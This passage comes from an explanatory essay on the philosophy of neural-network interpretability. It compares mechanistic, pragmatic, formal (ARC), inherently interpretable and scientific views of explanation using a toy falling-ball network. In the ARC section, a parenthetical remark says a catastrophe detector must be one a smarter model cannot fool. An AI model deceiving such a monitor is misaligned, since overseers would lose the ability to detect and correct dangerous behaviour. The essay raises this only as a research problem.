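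One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A map of the important pixels would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the classification is based on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these units can explain the mistake and predict similar ones, which ordinary reliability tests had not done.

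Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the mechanist view into a definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic if it meets four conditions:

- It is *model-level*: it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, which may choose among the network's suggested words or call other tools.
- It is *ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps.
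- It is *falsifiable*: some observation could show that it is wrong.

Two everyday examples illustrate the two middle conditions. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is a causal story, but aether doesn't exist. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but leaves out the steps by which the atoms make the cube heavy.

The formula n² is falsifiable, and the last row of the table shows that it is wrong outside the network's usual range. It fails the two middle conditions because no component of the network squares n and the formula has no steps to compare with the network's. The statement "unit k adds the distance for the kth tenth of a second" meets all four conditions.

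The formula n² can still be useful to a mechanist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, and n² describes the "what" well. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, here adding odd numbers, and the implementation level covers the hardware and arithmetic that carry it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place faithfulness at the algorithmic level. A formula can therefore correctly describe what a system computes without describing the procedure it uses.

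Few explanations of large networks would meet the condition about gaps if it were strict. Even Anthropic's attribution graphs have gaps, at their error terms and wherever the computation happens in attention. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and hold that the right precision depends on what someone wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more exact account than someone who wants to steer a model's tone.

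### Whether people could follow the mechanism

None of the four conditions requires that anybody understand the explanation, and a causal account of a language model with no gaps could run to millions of pages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this with a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, if the system falls within some class of complexity. The weak form covers only "most important behaviour".

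The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no explanation could translate into human terms. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form of the conjecture is true. They give no argument that it is true, and they leave the complexity class for others to define.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do compare it to the computer science result that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison gives little support by itself, because a person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and learn nothing about why it answers as it does. They therefore expect the explanation to be short as well, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters and does not grow with the number of possible inputs.

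Kästner and Crook offer some evidence that researchers who study networks can invent concepts for things that nobody had words for, as biologists have repeatedly done. Their main example is a group of units in InceptionV1 that detects curves. It spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, yet the team that studied it, which included Olah, could describe it in a few sentences. Units that detect simple stripes feed units that detect lines, which feed units that detect curves.

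This is a real success, but people already knew what a curve was. It is less clear that the method would work for something a network had learned that no person had noticed. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that this problem is serious and argue only that it is no reason to stop trying.

"Understandable" is also ambiguous. If a network had memorised a billion simple facts, a person could understand any one of them but could never hold them all in mind. This network would support the conjecture if the conjecture is about each part, but would be a counterexample if the conjecture is about the whole, even though the network contains no alien concepts.

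### Understanding as the aim

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to the people it concerns. Researchers therefore need an account of what understanding is before they can tell whether their methods achieve it. Philosophers have usually required explanations to be true, but Páez thinks many machine-learning models make this condition impossible to meet. He relaxes it and concludes that simpler, approximate models are the best way to understand a complex one. Fleisher's defence of surrogates as useful idealizations, discussed in the section on simple models, is similar.

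On the pragmatic view, how well n² explains the falling-ball network depends on who is using it. It may be an excellent explanation for a student, who can remember it and use it to check the output for any input from 0 to 10. For an engineer who wants to extend the network to twenty tenths of a second, it is poor and misleading because it doesn't show why the output stops at 100.

That seems right as a description of how people use explanations. But an explanation can also make people feel they understand without enabling them to do anything new, and anyone who looks only at reactions would count that as a success. The obvious fix is to test what a person can do after reading the explanation, such as predict the network's output on new inputs or after a change to one unit. Someone who relied on n² would fail on the last two rows of the table. More varied tests are harder to pass without knowing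 the mechanism, so meeting the pragmatic standard comes to require much of what the mechanists want.

Kästner and Crook point out that people often trust a technology because they believe that someone, somewhere, understands it deeply. Explanations tailored to patients and loan applicants may serve those readers well, but they don't produce such an expert. Kästner and Crook therefore want research on both tailored and mechanistic explanations, and suggest that the mechanistic kind, which is slower and takes more resources, may be worth doing only when the stakes are high.

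### Explanations written for a program

ARC doesn't require explanations to be understandable to humans. It expects most networks to contain mathematical structures far too complicated for a person to understand fully, so it imagines explanations written in a formal language. These explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided that ARC's estimator can use them. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that nearly all other interpretability research aims for.

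The position makes more sense in light of what ARC wants the estimates for. It describes a training scheme with two parts. A "catastrophe detector", perhaps a group of language models that investigate suspicious behaviour, labels each output of the main model as catastrophic or not. Training then alternates between searching for a range of inputs on which catastrophes are likely and adjusting the model to make them less likely. At each step, the scheme needs to know how probable a catastrophe is, which may be far too rare to measure by sampling. The estimate goes straight back into the training program, so nobody has to read the explanation behind it. (The scheme also needs a detector that a smarter model can't fool, which is a separate problem.)

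ARC would probably accept n² for the falling-ball network if the formula were derived from the weights. Using n², an estimator would get an average output of 35 over the eleven inputs, since the squares from 0 to 100 add up to 385. If the formula came from fitting a curve to the outputs, there would be no reason to trust it on an untried input. But it can also be derived from the output weights, which are consecutive odd numbers, because such numbers add up to squares. The weights also show that the formula stops working after n = 10. It doesn't matter to ARC that the network reaches the answer by a longer route, because the shortcut comes with a reason. A mechanist would say that this reason, which mentions the units and their weights, is the explanation, and that n² is only a consequence of it.

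Ayonrinde and Jaburi would object to an explanation that nobody can read. They discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that convince someone a statement is true without revealing why. In their view, such a proof gives good grounds for belief but no understanding. An unreadable explanation that leads to a trustworthy number would seem to do the same.

ARC can reply that people would still need to understand the estimator, a fixed algorithm that people had written and could study. They could know why it gives good estimates without reading the data it works on, much as someone can trust long division without memorising the answers. Relying on human understanding of the estimator is reasonable, but it makes the unreadable explanation only as trustworthy as the estimator's general theory, which ARC has not completed. It also doesn't help people who want to learn how the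 network works rather than how likely it is to misbehave.

### Building models that need no separate explanation

Rudin would throw away the network in this example. If n² always agrees with it, we can use n² and have nothing left to explain. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with its model is sometimes wrong, and Rudin doubts that anyone should rely on it for decisions about bail or medical treatment. Her example of a replacement is a list of three rules that uses age, sex and number of past offences to predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system whose formula is secret.

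The argument is strong against surrogates, which are supposed to give the same outputs as their targets, but weaker against mechanistic explanations. The short description of the curve detectors can be true even though it lacks the detail needed to classify a photograph and so cannot replace the network. The advice also has limits, because although a few rules can work for a table of ages and offences, nobody has a short formula that translates languages or writes programs.

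A team at the company Guide Labs has tried to extend Rudin's approach to language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label the training text. The finished model passes its activations through a concept module just before the output, so the score of each possible word is a sum:

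score of word y = Σ contribution of each concept to y + remainder

For example, a word might get 2.0 from a sports concept, 0.5 from a formal-tone concept and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total score of 2.8. If we remove the sports concept at that point, the score must fall to 0.8. The model calculates the score using this sum, so there is no fitting error.

The model also learns by filling in masked words, so its training includes inputs with parts missing. Such inputs are often off-distribution for the networks that people explain with LIME.

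Madsen and colleagues set out five requirements for an explanation. Its variables must be part of the computation that produces the output, a requirement they call nativeness. It must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. The change must be of a kind that training prepared the model for. The human description of each variable must be accurate. Together, the variables must account for at least a stated share of the output, and the rest must be reported.

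The falling-ball network does well on the first two requirements. Its output is a sum of contributions, and we can predict that switching off the third unit will lower the output by 5. The formula n² fails on nativeness. The third requirement is a problem for the intervention that exposed this failure. In ordinary use, unit 3 is always on when unit 4 is, so the intervention puts the network in a state it has never been in. That state is harmless here because only an addition follows, but in a deep network, later layers might react to it in ways that reveal little about how they normally operate.

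The paper claims that any other method might succeed on a particular model, but that none can guarantee success when the model's training did nothing to make the explanation valid. This agrees with the evidence in earlier sections about probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods that fit something to a finished network, but it goes too far as a claim about all explanation after training. A sound verifier gives a guaranteed bound on the accuracy of a network that wasn't trained with proofs in mind, and the derivation of n² from the weights is exact. Such guarantees currently exist only for small networks or narrow questions, so building interpretability into a model may still have a large practical advantage.

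Steerling-8B's guarantee is also narrow. The concept module holds about 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is. An exact sum shows that the sports concept added 2.0, but not how the transformer determined that the text was about sports. Madsen and colleagues promise answers to specified questions, not an account of every neuron. They also warn that a label can be incomplete. A variable called "sports" might carry information about gender too, which would make the label misleading even though the arithmetic was correct.

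Steerling-8B's loss in performance was moderate. It came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Across a thousandfold range of training budgets, the performance penalty for adding concepts was small and did not grow, while the company's own measures of interpretability improved. If outside researchers confirm this, one common argument against Rudin's advice, that readable models must be much weaker, will largely no longer apply to language models of this size.

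### What a model shows about the world

A physicist might instead study the falling-ball network to learn about falling. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon this way is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity.

One of Sullivan's cases is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even though nobody knows its inner details. Another case is a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers linked the result to a theory about hormones before birth. But the network could have relied on grooming or expression,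 so its accuracy doesn't show that it detected an effect of hormones.

The falling-ball network shows that explaining a model is separate from explaining what it models. Its mechanism matches a rule that Galileo published in the 17th century, that the distances a body falls in successive equal times are in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7. We can read that rule from the weights with complete certainty, but we need experiments, like Galileo's with balls rolling down slopes, to tell whether real balls obey it. If the training data had come from a faulty simulation, our explanation of the network would be just as good, but the physics would be wrong. The formula n² is an excellent law of falling bodies even though it misdescribes the network.

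Details of a model's inner workings can still supply part of the link. If a faithful explanation showed that the face classifier relied on glasses and beards, that network would no longer be evidence for the hormone theory. The two questions are different, but an answer to one can be evidence about the other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more willing to draw conclusions about the world from a network's success. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the accurate new predictions of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. In the same way, they argue, a network's accurate predictions on new data would be miraculous unless its internal representations corresponded at least roughly to real things. The argument supports less than it appears to, because the real thing may be only a quirk of the dataset. The newsgroup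 classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined did well on new posts partly because it had learned that the word "Posting" went with atheism in that one collection of messages.

### When several explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether each network has only one mechanism, as mechanists usually imply when they speak of *the* mechanism. They borrowed identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation and check each one.

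In one study, neither of two common strategies for explaining a network led to a unique answer. The first strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what the circuit computes. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it under interventions. Different algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in different places.

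A made-up network shows how this can happen. It has to decide whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. Its four hidden units are each 1 when their condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- h1: A or B
- h2: A and B
- h3: A but not B
- h4: B but not A

The output is ½·(h1 − h2) + ½·(h3 + h4), and the network answers yes if this is above ¼. The units h1 and h2 are enough by themselves, since they give ½ when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise. The units h3 and h4 are also enough by themselves. Someone who found only the first pair would report that the network checks for "either, but not both", while someone who found only the second would report that it checks two separate cases. Both circuits give the right answer on every possible input, but each report is incomplete because the network does both and adds the results.

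An experiment on the full network shows that the first report is incomplete, because switching off h1 and h2 doesn't destroy the network's ability. When two explanations predict different results for some experiment, at most one of them is right, and we can test them by doing the experiment. The choice between them may not matter if they predict the same results for every experiment. For example, we can describe the falling-ball network as adding 1 first and 19 last, or the other way round. Neither description is more correct, because the network computes a single weighted sum, which has no order.

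Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations pass the intervention tests researchers normally use. They discuss two ways to respond. A pragmatist can give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behavior and help people control it. Anyone who thinks understanding requires a single right answer will need stricter criteria, and for this they point to proposals for checking an explanation against several kinds of evidence at once.

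Sutter and colleagues' dilemma about non-linear maps shows how much what the tests allow affects which algorithms pass. Hadad and colleagues found that two minimal circuits can remain even after a proof of agreement. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decompositions vary from run to run, but they seem content with the pragmatic response because they suspect that many decompositions are equally faithful.

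Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure, and they apply the no-miracles argument a second time to show that researchers can find it. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations should when someone intervenes on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. This is a good reason to believe that a thoroughly tested explanation is at least partly true, but it doesn't rule out a rival that would pass the same tests. In the example, each of the two reports is partly true, and someone who had found only one could have used the same argument to conclude that it was the whole story.

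Madsen and colleagues address another kind of multiplicity, in which two networks with the same accuracy work differently inside and so have different explanations. They give every training run the same list of concepts and the same way of adding them up, which makes explanations comparable between runs. But the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found within a single network could still arise in the transformer below the concept module.

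### The objection that all science fits models

The strongest argument against forbidding free fitting in explanations of a network is that the same rule seems to disqualify scientific theories such as the law of falling bodies. Physicists choose a form of equation, adjust its constants until it agrees with measurements, and prefer the simpler of two equations that do equally well. They have no way to check, beyond what they can observe, that gravity really works as the equation describes.

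This defeats the strict form of the requirement, which allows no fitting at all. But other fitted models in the history of science failed as explanations. Ptolemy's astronomy placed the Earth at the centre and described each planet's path with circles moving on circles. Astronomers adjusted the circles to match the planets' observed positions, and the system predicted those positions well enough that people used it for over a thousand years. Astronomers could always adjust the circles again to fit more observations of the same kind. A different kind of observation counted decisively against the system. Through a telescope, Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which it could not do if it moved as Ptolemy's system required.

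The case shows what a successful theory has besides a good fit. It is supported by observations that played no part in setting its constants. Where possible, it can also be tested by intervention. Someone who doubts the law of falling bodies can change the height, the weight of the ball or the slope of a ramp and see whether the law still holds. Finally, physicists know the law's limits. It fails for a feather in air, and they can explain why and calculate roughly when the failure will matter. The formula 3·x2 from the first section had no such independent evidence, tests or known limits.

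Astronomers can't move planets, so intervention cannot be essential to every science. But as Kästner and Crook point out, people who study networks can carry out any experiment with complete precision. An explanation supported only by its fit to observations is therefore harder to defend for a network than for a distant star, because researchers can usually run the missing tests.

The work on curve detectors is an example of an explanation passing such tests. The researchers first had to rule out that the units recognised particular curved objects rather than curves in general. They made artificial images and found that the units responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shapes were filled in. One member of the team then built a curve detector by hand, setting the weights between units according to the proposed explanation, and found that it responded to the same images in much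 the same way as the original.

Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false. A trained copy would also give outputs similar to the original's, because training adjusts it until it does. The hand-built detector instead got its weights from a claim about how the original works, so if the claim had been wrong, nothing in the procedure would have made the responses agree.
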